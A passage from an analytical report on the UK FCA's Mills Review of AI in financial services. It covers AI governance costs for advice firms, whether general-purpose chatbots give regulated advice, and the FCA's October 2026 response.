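The better argument for the recommendation is that some problems are visible only in combined results from many firms. Suppose 40 advice firms use the same drafting tool, and each produces 500 reports a year and reviews a random 10%. An update doubles the share of faulty reports from 3% to 6%. A typical firm will now find about two faults a year instead of one. It is unlikely to notice the change, because it had about a one in three chance of finding two or more in a year before the update. Across all 40 firms, though, reviewers will find about 24 faults in three months instead of 12, which would give anyone who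 could see the combined figures good reason to call the supplier.

The FCA would need structured data from firms to see them, meaning information in a fixed format that software can read directly. Mills wants firms to provide timely data of this kind on customer outcomes, but leaves the details for later work. For suitability reports, each record might show the product type, the AI tool's version, whether a person checked the report and any fault they found. The FCA could then see that the faults began with a particular version.

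Badly designed data would mislead the FCA. The firm that reads every report finds 12 faults a year, while the one that reads only a sample finds one. If each sends only its total, the careful firm looks much worse, which gives firms a reason to check fewer reports. If each also says how many reports it checked, both show a fault rate of 2.4%, and the FCA can see that one of them checks far more.

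Mills expects regular data to replace some of the FCA's one-off requests, which could save firms time. He accepts that small firms may need simpler ways to send the data, a longer transition or a different arrangement. He also warns that the FCA will have to decide which problems are big enough to pursue, because reacting to every anomaly could discourage firms from trying anything new.

Firms may notice this proposal before any of his others. According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the FCA indicated at the launch that it expects to move towards the new model. Deloitte, which advises financial firms on regulation, expects supervision to change quickly and "feel very different" even if the FCA writes no rules specific to AI. The regulators' response to one new AI model shows how they currently handle a shared risk. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills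 Review says about AI in financial services* reports that the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos led the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury to hold urgent talks with the largest financial firms about cyber security. Such talks are hard to extend to thousands of small advice firms.

### Byrne, Gregory and the advisers on what firms should do now

Charlotte Byrne, AI lead at the financial services consultancy Capco, is glad that the FCA has not proposed a new AI rulebook, because she thinks one could soon become outdated. She prefers to build on the Consumer Duty, accountability and governance, with stronger controls as AI takes on more responsibility. She thinks most organisations know what good AI governance looks like, and that the harder part is building it into design, deployment and monitoring rather than leaving it to a final compliance check.

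Her second point is convincing and close to Davies's remark about afterthoughts. The 100 test cases are easy to describe, but someone has to choose them, agree the right answers, update them every April and have the authority to switch off a tool that the sales team likes. Consultancies such as Capco charge for this kind of work.

Byrne probably overestimates how much firms already know. About a third of the financial leaders in ArvatoConnect's survey didn't know how to test an AI tool for vulnerable customers before launch. The firms that wrote to Mills asked him what reasonable steps would look like, which suggests they didn't know. They may understand the principles of governance well but still be unsure how much governance the FCA expects.

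Matthew Gregory, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, gives a different reason for acting soon. He says firms are "no longer masters of their own destiny" because their customers, other firms and shared systems are using more AI, so firms "must adapt their governance models now". He also thinks they need to reconsider their in-house skills and experience.

If Gregory is right, even a firm that bans AI needs some AI governance. A client might arrive with a retirement plan that a chatbot wrote, or give an AI agent her login to the firm's website. The firm's software supplier might add an AI feature in a routine update. A short policy could cover most of this by having advisers ask clients whether they have used AI, confirm large withdrawals by phone and check what each software update does. Davies and Byrne are mainly concerned with the AI that firms choose to use, so they leave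 out Gregory's point.

Most lawyers and consultants describe the review as a mixture of continuity and change. Jessica Caws and Cheryl Tham of the law firm Birketts write in *What the FCA's Mills review means for financial services*, published on 7 September, that the FCA doesn't currently propose a standalone AI rulebook, but that its expectations will need to evolve as AI becomes more autonomous. Freshfields adds that most firms so far use AI as operators or collaborators, two of the three stages at which Mills thinks the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work well.

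An advice firm still has the same basic duty to give suitable advice, whether a person, a template or a language model drafts the report. But the FCA may change how much proof it wants and how often it asks for it. A firm that does nothing because there are no new rules could find that its evidence is too thin, even if its advice is good.

Two other advisers see governance as the limit on how far firms can go with AI. The professional services firm S&W, in *The Mills Review and the governance response*, calls it a key practical constraint on safe adoption and says the review aligns closely with S&W's own new governance framework. Michael Sicsic, who runs a consultancy, tells insurers in *Mills Review means AI governance is now a boardroom issue* that moving fastest won't bring them success (Sicsic, 2026). Nearly everyone who makes this argument sells governance in some form, so their agreement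 is weaker evidence than it would be if firms that have to pay for governance also agreed.

### Goodwin's question and the cost to small firms

Andrew Goodwin, chief executive of the financial advice firm Truly Independent, treats the review as evidence that the FCA is "playing catch-up" in his column of 1 September, *As the regulator plays catch-up, should advisers race towards AI's cutting edge?* (Goodwin, 2026). He joked that the review reminded him of the television programme *The Late Late Show*. His title gives the practical problem for advisers, which is whether to race towards AI's cutting edge while the regulator catches up.

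The FCA would partly agree with Davies. Deloitte quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, as saying that technology is "moving much faster" than regulation. Mills writes that AI companies released more than 20 frontier models (those among the most capable available) after he began work in late 2025, but he still advises the FCA not to rush into writing rules. That seems sensible for suitability reports, where the existing duty covers a faulty draft. "Catch-up" is a fairer description of the guidance on reasonable steps, which firms had been requesting since before the review.

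Rob DeDominicis of GBST, which sells technology to wealth managers, says in *You don't need to wait until 2030 for AI to pay off* (2026) that firms shouldn't wait for the industry to agree which work is higher-risk before they use AI. He is right about many tasks. An adviser can check and correct an AI summary in a few minutes if she attended the meeting. But before a firm lets AI draft pension transfer reports, it does need its own view of which work is higher-risk, which it can form without waiting for the rest of the industry. The table above shows how much depends on reading the right reports.

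Small firms have less time for this. Model Office found that the average advice firm spends 13 hours a week on compliance, with a range of seven to 18 hours, according to Baxter in *More than half of advisers are testing AI and regtech*. Firms spent only 34% of their time on client meetings, and 53% were testing AI and regtech. Model Office sells software that promises to cut compliance time, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. The 53% figure also combines AI with regtech, so it doesn't show how many firms use AI to draft advice.

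Suppose a firm with two advisers produces 60 suitability reports a year and AI saves an hour on each. Reading every draft carefully takes 20 hours. Maintaining test cases, monitoring drift, assessing the supplier and writing formal reports on all of it might take another 80 hours, so the firm would lose 40 hours a year by using AI. A firm that produces 5,000 reports could spend 400 hours on those extra controls and use less than five minutes of the hour saved on each report.

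Small firms have an advantage because they can read every report. If a firm produces 60 reports a year and 3% are faulty, it will have about two faulty reports a year. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults will miss one roughly every three years. The firm doesn't need statistics to detect drift if someone checks every report against the client's file. It could spend another ten hours a year choosing a supplier and keeping a simple record, and still save 30 hours.

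Large firms have different staff do the work, check it and audit the checks, but in a very small firm one person may do all three. An adviser who has just accepted an AI draft is less likely than a colleague to notice what it left out. Software like Davies's could provide a second check, if it is cheap enough and the firm has tested it on known faults. Suppliers could run one set of tests for all their customers and publish the results, which would save hundreds of small firms from testing the same tool separately.

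Mills makes some allowance for this. In recommendation 3 he asks the FCA to keep its expectations proportionate to the AI's autonomy and risk, and in recommendation 6 he proposes giving small firms more time and simpler ways to send data. But the client loses the same £28,600 whatever the size of her adviser's firm. A small firm could therefore reasonably ask the FCA for less paperwork, but it would have a weaker case for sending out pension transfer reports without anyone reading them first.

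## The dispute over whether ChatGPT and similar tools should be regulated

The controls in Mills's third recommendation apply only to firms the FCA already supervises. An adviser who sends a client an AI-drafted pension report is accountable to the FCA for it, but a company whose chatbot gives the same client a similar suggestion may not be. Between July and September 2026, trade bodies, lawyers and members of the House of Lords argued about whether to change this. One solicitor questioned whether the law needs to change, because he thinks chatbots may already be giving regulated advice.

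### What recommendation 1 asks the FCA to find out

Mills asks the FCA to study how people use general-purpose AI tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. The study would also cover the harm these people might suffer, how far they have moved along the autonomy spectrum, and the effects on competition, innovation and growth. Lawyers would work with policy and competition experts to examine where guidance becomes advice in a conversation, when the company behind a general-purpose tool is acting by way of business, and how the rules on promoting and arranging investments apply when a single chat runs from a first question to a purchase.

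The FCA would then choose whether to amend its guidance, recommend that government move the boundary, or leave things as they are. It can amend its guidance alone, but guidance only explains how the FCA interprets the law, and a court may interpret the law differently.

Moving the regulatory boundary can take years. Buy Now Pay Later lending took about six years to come under regulation, according to the FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. Investment consultants, who advise pension funds and other large investors, are still outside the boundary. The competition regulator recommended in 2018 that the FCA supervise them, but the government announced in May 2025 that it no longer planned to legislate. The FCA still listed this among the changes it wants in its March 2026 perimeter report.

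Some law firms described the recommendation more carefully than others. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* tells clients that the FCA "will" review the perimeter within three to six months. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) correctly presents the review as a recommendation, and adds that Mills leaves open whether anything changes afterwards. But it says the review should be launched within three to six months, whereas Mills wants it finalised in that time, which means by January 2027 at the latest.

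Mills also wants the FCA to consider, in the longer term, asking the government for stronger powers under three existing regimes over businesses outside the regulatory perimeter.

The Designated Activities Regime lets the Treasury name an activity. The FCA can then make rules for anyone who carries it on, even a business that needs no FCA authorisation. The Critical Third Parties regime lets the Treasury bring major suppliers, such as cloud companies, under the regulators' direct oversight. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Act also lets the CMA set rules of conduct for the most powerful digital companies.

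The Designated Activities Regime looks like the best fit for chatbots. For example, the Treasury could designate automated suggestions about moving a pension, and the FCA could require each one to tell people to check for guarantees first. The AI company would not need to become an authorised financial firm. Mills asks for "direct" powers here. He doesn't explain the term, but it presumably means that the FCA could designate an activity without waiting for the Treasury.

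The Critical Third Parties regime is a poorer fit. It is meant for problems such as an outage at a model company that half the banks rely on, whereas bad answers about pensions don't threaten the financial system. Mills acknowledges that the regime currently covers only systemic issues and wants it widened, but doesn't say how far. The consumer law powers would help most if a company misled people, for instance by letting its chatbot tell savers that the Financial Ombudsman Service would cover the chatbot's mistakes.

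Much of what he proposes needs no new law. The FCA could already monitor how much people rely on AI answers, talk to developers about their plans, and agree with the CMA which regulator should act on a given problem.

### One pension question and four legal tests

A 45-year-old man with £40,000 in cash in his personal pension might tell a free chatbot his age, say he hopes to retire at 67 and ask what to do with the money. The chatbot might reply that, with 22 years to go, he should move it all into Fund A, a low-cost global share fund.

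Whether the company behind the chatbot needs FCA permission depends mainly on the Regulated Activities Order 2001, which lists the activities that are regulated. The FCA explained this to a business in informal advice published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators (DRCF (2025)).

The answer looks like a personal recommendation because the chatbot told him to take a particular step with a particular investment, based on his own circumstances. If it had said only that shares have usually beaten cash over 22 years, it would have named no investment and given only guidance. A footnote saying "this is not financial advice" probably wouldn't change this, since the test is what the customer would reasonably take the answer to mean.

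The debate over the review has mostly treated the personal recommendation as the dividing line for regulation. That is generally right for authorised firms, but since 2018 the order has applied a wider test to businesses without authorisation. They can need permission to advise someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice isn't tailored to that person. On this point, the law is therefore stricter with a company such as OpenAI than with a pension provider. An exclusion covers newspapers and regularly updated information services whose main purpose isn't to give investment advice, but a chatbot's private answer to one user's question is very different from a newspaper column.

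The company must also be acting by way of business, and it has a better defence on this point. Investment advice meets this test only if the company carries on the business of giving it, which is narrower than being a business. The factors in the FCA's guidance include continuity, commercial purpose, the scale of the activity and its share of everything the company does.

Investment recommendations can be a small share of a chatbot's conversations and still be numerous. Suppose people in the UK have five million conversations a day with a chatbot, and one in 500 ends with a recommendation of a particular investment. The company could fairly say that it isn't in the advice business, because only 0.2% of the conversations lead to a recommendation. But the chatbot would make 10,000 recommendations a day, as many as the firm in the earlier example, with its 500 suitability reports a year, would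 make in 20 years.

A company based abroad could also rely on the order's exclusion for some advice that overseas businesses give to UK customers who approached them first. It is not clear whether this exclusion would protect an AI company with a London office.

The rules on financial promotions also bar a business without authorisation from inviting or inducing people to invest unless an authorised firm has approved the content. The business only has to be communicating in the course of business, so these rules could catch a company that escapes the advice test. But an inducement has to involve some attempt to persuade. A chatbot that answered a user's question even-handedly might not be promoting anything, while one that steered people towards Fund A because the fund's provider paid for each new customer probably would be.

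Arranging means helping to bring about a transaction. Filling in the form and submitting the switch almost certainly counts as arranging, but talking about Fund A does not.

| What the chatbot does for him | Advice? | Promotion? | Arranging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that shares have usually beaten cash over 22 years | No | Probably not | No |
| Tells him to move his £40,000 into Fund A | Probably | Possibly | No |
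| Adds a link to Fund A, whose provider pays for each new customer | Probably | Probably | Possibly |
| Also completes and submits the switch | Probably | Probably | Almost certainly |

The "advice" and "arranging" columns assume that the company is acting by way of business, which is the hardest part to predict.

### Fatchett against the FCA

In its perimeter report, the FCA says that people using general-purpose tools "aren't receiving regulated advice" and aren't currently protected by the ombudsman or the compensation scheme. But the FCA thinks a language model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice likely falls inside the perimeter. The law firm Katten makes the same distinction in *Charlotte Hill discusses FCA findings on young investors, AI and the limits*.

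Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor at FS Legal, disputes the FCA's conclusion in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, an article for Professional Adviser, whose readers compete with chatbots for clients. He writes that the conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", and he tested it by asking a selection of widely available AI models for specific financial advice.

Asking the models is a sensible way to find out whether they make personal recommendations, but it can't establish that their developers are in the business of making them, and the FCA's position probably depends on that. A developer's purpose affects what business it is in. If only the words of the answer mattered, it would be hard to see why the same recommendation should be inside the perimeter when it comes from a specialist tool and outside when it comes from ChatGPT. The article's title includes the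 phrase "obvious breach", but there is an acknowledgement in its subheading that "there are genuine legal complications".

The FCA's warning to consumers, "You aren't receiving regulated advice", is also ambiguous. People who take advice from an unauthorised business can't use the ombudsman or the compensation scheme, even if the business is breaking the law by advising them. The warning could therefore be true whether or not the AI companies are acting legally. But the FCA lists general-purpose tools under "other issues outside our perimeter", and one of its executives told the House of Lords the same in September, so the FCA does seem to mean that the activity itself is unregulated.

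The dispute matters because carrying on a regulated activity without permission is a criminal offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. If Fatchett is right, the FCA would have to act against some of the largest technology companies in the world or explain why it wasn't doing so, and it couldn't wait for Parliament to change which activities are regulated.

Mills doesn't take a side in the dispute. He says that personalised answers are "likely to resemble" regulated activity but may fall outside the regulatory perimeter, and he lists the business test among the questions for the FCA's lawyers. This at least implies that the FCA's published position isn't final.

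### A level playing field, and which way to level it

Regulated firms mostly want the FCA to deal with AI companies without waiting for a court. In a statement quoted by Brearley, Maria Fritzsche, senior policy adviser at the trade body PIMFA, said Mills was right to consider how the regulatory perimeter should evolve. Her reasons were supporting consumers' confidence and "maintaining a level playing field for regulated firms".

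Brian Byrnes of the savings app Moneybox goes further and wants the same standards to apply to any AI that gives people financial guidance. He says the work cannot wait. Taken literally, his proposal would extend regulation well beyond its current boundary, because a business can give guidance without FCA permission. It would cover a newspaper with an AI search box on its money pages, for example. Byrnes may have meant only guidance that amounts to advice, in which case he and Fritzsche want much the same thing.

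Regulated firms had made the same complaint to Mills before the review, and it has merit. If a pension provider's own chatbot told our 45-year-old to buy Fund A, the provider would have to show that the fund was suitable for him. The provider might reasonably offer him only general information instead, and he might then understandably go back to ChatGPT.

UKCFA, the trade body for UK crowdfunding platforms, expects this regulatory gap to push savers towards risk. In *AI and retail investment*, it warns that regulated firms will use AI responsibly "and lose traction with investors", and compares the gap to the one that allowed London Capital & Finance to go unchecked before it collapsed in 2019. The comparison is odd because the FCA had authorised London Capital & Finance. Many customers took this as a sign that its bonds were safe, although issuing them was unregulated. The same confusion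 could follow if the FCA regulated part of what a chatbot does, since few users would know which of its answers the rules covered.

The FCA could make competition between AI companies and regulated firms fairer by putting more duties on the AI companies or by letting the regulated firms do more. In his discussion of targeted support, Mills suggests that the FCA might later adjust that regime so that firms can use AI "on a more individualised basis", once the risk of error has fallen. A provider could then give our saver an answer based on his own age and pension without taking on every duty of full advice. PIMFA's members and Moneybox might gain more from this than from new rules for OpenAI, and savers would gain a supervised source of help while still being able to use ChatGPT and similar tools.

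### Herbst and Salem on how much has changed

Jonathan Herbst, global head of financial services at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reads recommendation 1 mainly as a question about how the existing frameworks should adapt if people come to rely on AI from a few large technology companies to make financial decisions. He says Mills "is not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech". His colleague Matthew Gregory sounds more urgent and expects a substantial new phase of work at the FCA.

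Omar Salem was more excited. In *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, a City AM column published on 7 July, he wrote that the FCA "has finally accepted" that AI is coming (Salem, 2026). He described a significant shift in tone from the FCA's earlier position that it needed no new AI rules. Under that position, he said, the FCA left firms to work out for themselves how its handbook applied to AI.

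The law firm Burges Salmon drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same report. According to its *Keeping an eye on AI*, nothing in the report suggests that the FCA wants to write new rules.

Salem and Burges Salmon disagree partly because they are describing different parties. Salem is right about Mills, whose January paper repeated the FCA's plan to rely on existing frameworks but who was asking for new powers by July. Burges Salmon is right about the FCA, which had not adopted any of Mills's recommendations. It was therefore too early in July to say that the regulator had changed its position, rather than just one executive who was about to leave.

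Salem could have cited better support from the Bank of England. The week before the review came out, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden signalled for the first time that increasingly capable AI agents might need their own regulation, according to Insurance Journal (2026). She said relying on a human to check everything they do was unlikely to be realistic. However, her concern was financial stability, which agents can threaten without recommending financial products to anyone.

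### The case for leaving chatbots outside

The best argument against extending the regulatory perimeter is that people would lose free help. An AI company that faced the full rules on advice might program its chatbot to refuse questions about pensions and investments in the UK. The company would lose little by doing so, because such questions are a small part of the chatbot's use.

The number of people affected is uncertain but large. Lloyds Banking Group's 2025 Consumer Digital Index found that 56% of adults, or about 28 million people, had used AI for financial advice in the previous year, according to ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*. Yonder's figure of 16% would be about nine million people. The surveys must have counted very different things, but even on the lower figure, more people get help with money from chatbots than from traditional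 advisers.

Some of that help is bad, including the 11% of answers that PensionBee's experts judged potentially harmful. A ban that removed every answer in their test would take away more than eight acceptable answers for each harmful one. Assuming people act on good and bad answers equally often, savers would be better off only if a harmful answer did at least eight times as much harm as an acceptable one did good. That seems quite possible for questions about merging an old pension, since losing a valuable guarantee can cost tens of thousands of pounds, but very unlikely for questions about how a pension works.

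In PensionBee's test, a handful of questions produced most of the harm. This is an argument for narrow rules, because a rule covering only those subjects could prevent much of the harm without restricting the other help the tools give.

Enforcement would also be difficult. The FCA can read an advice firm's files, but chatbot conversations are private, run into the millions, and may differ each time someone asks the same question. Many of the developers are overseas. Some models are free to download and can run on a person's own computer, which leaves no company to authorise or fine. If the rules made the best-known chatbots less helpful, some people would switch to tools the FCA had even less chance of influencing.

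The largest AI companies can afford compliance departments, but a start-up with a free budgeting assistant may not be able to. Rules that regulated firms wanted in order to make competition fairer could therefore protect Google and OpenAI from smaller rivals. The FCA would also need more staff, and it raises its money from the firms it regulates.

Many of those asking for a wider regulatory perimeter would benefit from it. PIMFA's members charge for advice, and Moneybox and PensionBee want savers to use their apps. The FCA has said that its role "is not to protect incumbents" but to make sure that competition works for consumers and the economy. The firms may still be right about harm, but their commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting that regulating their competitors would also be good for savers.

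The FCA's existing alternative to regulating these tools is to make sure people know what isn't regulated. Katten reports that in an FCA survey of 666 investors aged 18 to 40, 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. General consumer law is another option. In 2022 the FCA used it to get four Buy Now Pay Later lenders to change unfair contract terms while their loans were still outside its regulatory perimeter. It could try something similar with the terms on which AI companies offer financial help. Mills is less sure that this would be enough, citing the Law Commission's 2025 finding that consumer protection law applies to any technology but may need reform to work well for AI.

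The case against requiring full authorisation for general-purpose chatbots looks strong, but the case against any intervention is much weaker, especially for decisions that people can't reverse.

The developers have been less prominent in the argument than the firms that compete with them. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not immediately available when Insurance Journal's report on the review went out. Elsewhere, AI companies have pointed to the warnings on their products, and the FCA urged them in October to make the limits of chatbot guidance clearer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). techUK used its response to promote its work on open finance and fraud. It would be useful to know whether the developers would refuse to answer or pay to comply if the regulatory perimeter moved, since the whole argument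 about lost help depends on this.

### Peers question the FCA, and insurers move into ChatGPT

The dispute reached Parliament on 2 September, when the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee questioned the FCA. The committee, chaired by Baroness Noakes, was holding an inquiry into consumer insurance (Insurance Times, 2026). ChatGPT came up because a peer had found AI useful for understanding insurance, according to Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*.

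The peer suggested that ChatGPT was taking over work done by price comparison websites, which the FCA regulates. David Geale, the FCA's executive director of consumers, payments and competition, replied that people can buy through a comparison site, which earns something from the purchase. "At the moment, you can't execute through the AI," he said. He accepted that agentic AI might change this and that the FCA needed to watch it very closely. When pressed on whether the FCA should monitor AI that told people whether a policy suited them, he said Parliament decides what the FCA regulates.

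Geale's distinction explains why a chatbot might not be arranging insurance, but not why it isn't advising. A human adviser who tells a client which policy to buy needs permission even if the client buys it herself. Similarly, in the peer's example, the AI had said whether a policy was suitable and how it compared with others. Geale came closer to a legal answer when he said that AI firms "aren't necessarily doing it by way of regulated business".

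His account of the technology was also slightly out of date. Chmiel (2026) reported in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* that at least ten brokers had connected AI agents to live client accounts by the day the review came out. Geale could answer that the brokers, not the AI companies, carry out those trades.

Insurers are also moving into ChatGPT. Deloitte's *Rethinking insurance distribution in personal lines for the AI-empowered consumer*, citing Insurance Post, reports that more than 100 insurance apps were waiting to go live in ChatGPT's app store. Aviva, Experian and MoneySuperMarket were among the companies that already had apps there, offering comparisons and early-stage quotes inside the chat. Aviva was the first major UK insurer to launch one. In May, Insurance Post's *Aviva bets on ChatGPT becoming major sales channel* reported that the insurer expected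 AI-led distribution to become a "material" source of sales in the medium term.

An insurer remains responsible for the quote its app supplies, but it has less control over what the chatbot does with that quote. Suppose a woman asks for the best home insurance and two apps return prices. One policy costs £240 a year with a £500 excess, the part of any claim that she must pay herself. The other costs £270 with a £100 excess. The chatbot recommends the £240 policy and doesn't mention the excess. If a burst pipe does £1,500 of damage that year, she will pay £740 in premium and excess, compared with £370 under the other policy.

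Both insurers supplied complete information, but the chatbot left out the part that mattered. A comparison site that earned commission on the sale would be accountable to the FCA for presenting the policies that way. Whether the AI company would also be accountable depends on questions that Mills wants the FCA's lawyers to examine, and the answer may change if the company starts charging insurers a fee for each customer. Mills lists referral fees and paid placement among the changes that could allow a business very like a regulated one to develop outside the regulatory perimeter before the rules are updated.

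Figueiredo (2026) noted in *AI tests UK financial regulations' scope along with firms' cyber defenses* that the FCA had not yet responded to the Mills Review on 8 September. Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* that two days later the FCA was considering a review of whether its perimeter needs to expand. Mills had recommended the perimeter review more than nine weeks earlier. The FCA had less than four months left to decide whether to hold it, gather the evidence and reach a conclusion by the latest date in his timetable.

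## The FCA's answer in October 2026 and what followed

The FCA gave its fuller answer to the Mills Review on 19 October 2026, fifteen weeks after publishing it. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech that day, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series. The FCA also published the examples of good and poor AI practice it had promised firms. According to EconoTimes, Rusu said the regulator was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work.

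That may not change much, even though it sounds like a strong endorsement. Mills had mostly asked the FCA to "consider" actions, some of which were already under way. For example, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (Rusu, 2026) announced the next phase of the AI Lab in April, 11 weeks before Mills recommended expanding the Lab. The FCA could therefore incorporate that recommendation without changing its plans.

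EconoTimes doesn't name the seventh recommendation or explain why the FCA treated it differently. It seems most likely to be the free public guidance service. The FCA's October announcements touched on the regulatory perimeter, AI incidents, existing duties, the AI Lab and agents that act for customers. A briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), adds that the FCA is becoming an "agentic regulator", which covers the recommendation on supervision. The public service would need money and partners from outside the FCA, so it is harder to add to existing work. But this is a guess, and the other possibility is the perimeter review.

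### Disclaimers for chatbots

Rusu said AI could give people much wider access to financial tools and information. But she said it could also "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" and the protections people receive (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). She called on AI providers to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to the financial information and advice their tools generate.

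The request doesn't bind companies. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, so it has no rule to enforce against a company that ignores Rusu's request. It also set no deadline.

Roach (2026), in *Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred*, reports that Rusu said only 40% of people using AI for advice recognised that they had no recourse if something went wrong. The figure appears to come from Yonder's survey, where it covered the whole sample, not just AI users. False beliefs about protection were more common among the AI users in that sample, so the problem may be worse among the people Rusu was describing.

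A well-written disclaimer could correct those beliefs. "If you follow this and lose money, you can't complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service" is much more useful than the warnings chatbots already carry, which say that AI can make mistakes.

Neither would have helped the woman in the earlier pension example, whose chatbot left out her guaranteed annuity rate. She would have known she had no protection, but she still wouldn't have known to ask about the guarantee. PensionBee's November criticism of disclaimers applies here too.

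"Proportionate" could be the most useful word in Rusu's request. Suppose a saver asks a chatbot 50 money questions in a year and only one is about transferring a pension. If the same warning appears under all 50 answers, she will probably have stopped reading it by the time she asks about the transfer. A prompt to ask her old provider about guarantees, shown only when she mentions a transfer, could save her £2,000 a year. This would be a safeguard rather than a disclaimer, and it goes further than Rusu asked.

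### Equal rules and the perimeter review

Regulated firms had wanted more than disclaimers. Before the Mills Review came out, the Investing and Saving Alliance, a trade body, warned of "widespread consumer harm" from unregulated AI tools, according to mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools*. The alliance said the FCA could either put guardrails on those tools and police the boundary, or relax the requirements on regulated advisers so they could compete.

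The FCA showed little enthusiasm for the first. "Our answer is not simply to expand our remit," Rusu said in October, explaining that the FCA wanted to clarify the existing boundary. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change around AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

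The second option looks more promising for firms. The trade body made its complaint as a consultation on simplified advice was closing. Simplified advice is a narrower and cheaper form of regulated advice, usually covering a single need. Easier rules for it would let a pension provider offer more help, but they would not make ChatGPT's answers safer.

Woodroffe's remark also matters for the perimeter review, which Mills wanted the FCA to finish between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027. One of the three outcomes he allowed for was a recommendation that government change legislation to move the perimeter. If Woodroffe was ruling out any legislation that touches AI, the FCA had rejected that outcome before publishing the evidence meant to inform the choice. If she meant only a dedicated AI law, all three outcomes remain open. Rusu's "not simply" also leaves some room for legislative change.

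It is unclear whether the FCA had started the perimeter review by 6 December. In September it was still considering one, and EconoTimes's account of the October speech gives no start or finish date. On 6 December the latest date in Mills's timetable was still a month away, so the review was not yet late, and the timetable doesn't bind the FCA.

A review that began after Rusu's speech would have had 11 weeks, including Christmas. The FCA already has evidence on how people use AI from Yonder's results and its own July survey of younger investors, in which about 80% of the less experienced had used AI for help with investing. But neither survey measures how much money people gained or lost by following a chatbot's answer. The FCA would need that evidence to decide whether stricter rules would do more good than harm. It may be hard to collect in 11 weeks, because the AI companies hold the conversations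 and people who lost a pension guarantee may not know it.

### Clarity on existing duties

The FCA did keep its other dated promise, made in June, to share good and poor practice later in the year. It shared them on 19 October, about ten weeks before the Treasury Committee's deadline for practical guidance.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) takes its examples from talks with industry, supervisory work and the AI Lab. The lab's programmes include AI Live Testing, which helps firms test AI in real conditions, and the Supercharged Sandbox, for earlier experiments. Firms that volunteer for such programmes are probably more confident about AI than most, so the good examples may be hard for an ordinary firm to copy.

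Latham & Watkins groups the material into three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. EconoTimes reports that the examples cover testing results across groups of customers, deciding who is responsible, and preparing for AI services to fail. According to Grice, Rusu also described poor practice at some firms, which were building tools that met no defined need, excluded vulnerable customers or could do less than the firms claimed.

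Testing across groups of customers can reveal a problem that an overall figure hides. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 honest claims a year and its AI wrongly flags 200 of them as suspicious, an error rate of 2% that might seem acceptable. If 1,000 of the claims come from people who speak limited English, and 100 of the wrongly flagged claims are theirs, they face an error rate of 10%, compared with 1.1% for everyone else. The insurer would need to find out why, and perhaps have a person read those claims before delaying payment.

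The FCA was firmer about suppliers. According to O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, it warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers. It also says firms remain responsible for AI services that third parties supply. Lenders had complained about carrying the risk for technology they don't control, but the FCA's position leaves that risk with them.

The examples add no new requirements, which is close to what part of the industry had requested. TheCityUK's submission to Mills, *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, reported that some of the trade body's members wanted non-binding examples based on particular scenarios. Others worried that extra clarification would "harden into de facto prescriptive rules".

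Those members may have been right to worry. Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to examine firms' use of AI more closely. It advises them to compare each use with the good and poor examples, and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. A firm that does something different breaks no rule, but a supervisor may well ask why. Cautious compliance teams will probably treat the good examples as a checklist. (Law firms also earn fees from helping clients with this work.)

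In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley, a senior actuarial director at Broadstone, welcomed the publication as a reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass". He pointed out that insurers use AI in both customer-facing and back-office work, and said they need different controls for different uses. This is sensible, because the insurer above should worry much more about AI that delays claims than about AI that summarises internal meetings. But Bradley doesn't say which controls each use needs, and firms had mostly been asking for that kind of detail.

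David Rundle of BCLP, by contrast, still found the FCA's expectations unclear. In its examples, the FCA tells senior managers to decide who is responsible for an AI system and to test its results, which helps firms that had done neither. But a manager who already does both would still want to know how much testing counts as reasonable steps, and Rundle's criticism suggests that the FCA has not settled this. In November, *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (Prickett, 2026) covered the examples for compliance staff. The FCA last updated its own page for the publication on 1 December.

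The FCA also planned to publish, in the week of 26 October, a joint survey with the Bank of England on firms' use of AI. EconoTimes's summary says that the regulator plans to test how firms use the technology, but the summary gives a date only for this survey. A survey can show how many firms say they understand their AI but not whether they do.

### Liability for AI agents

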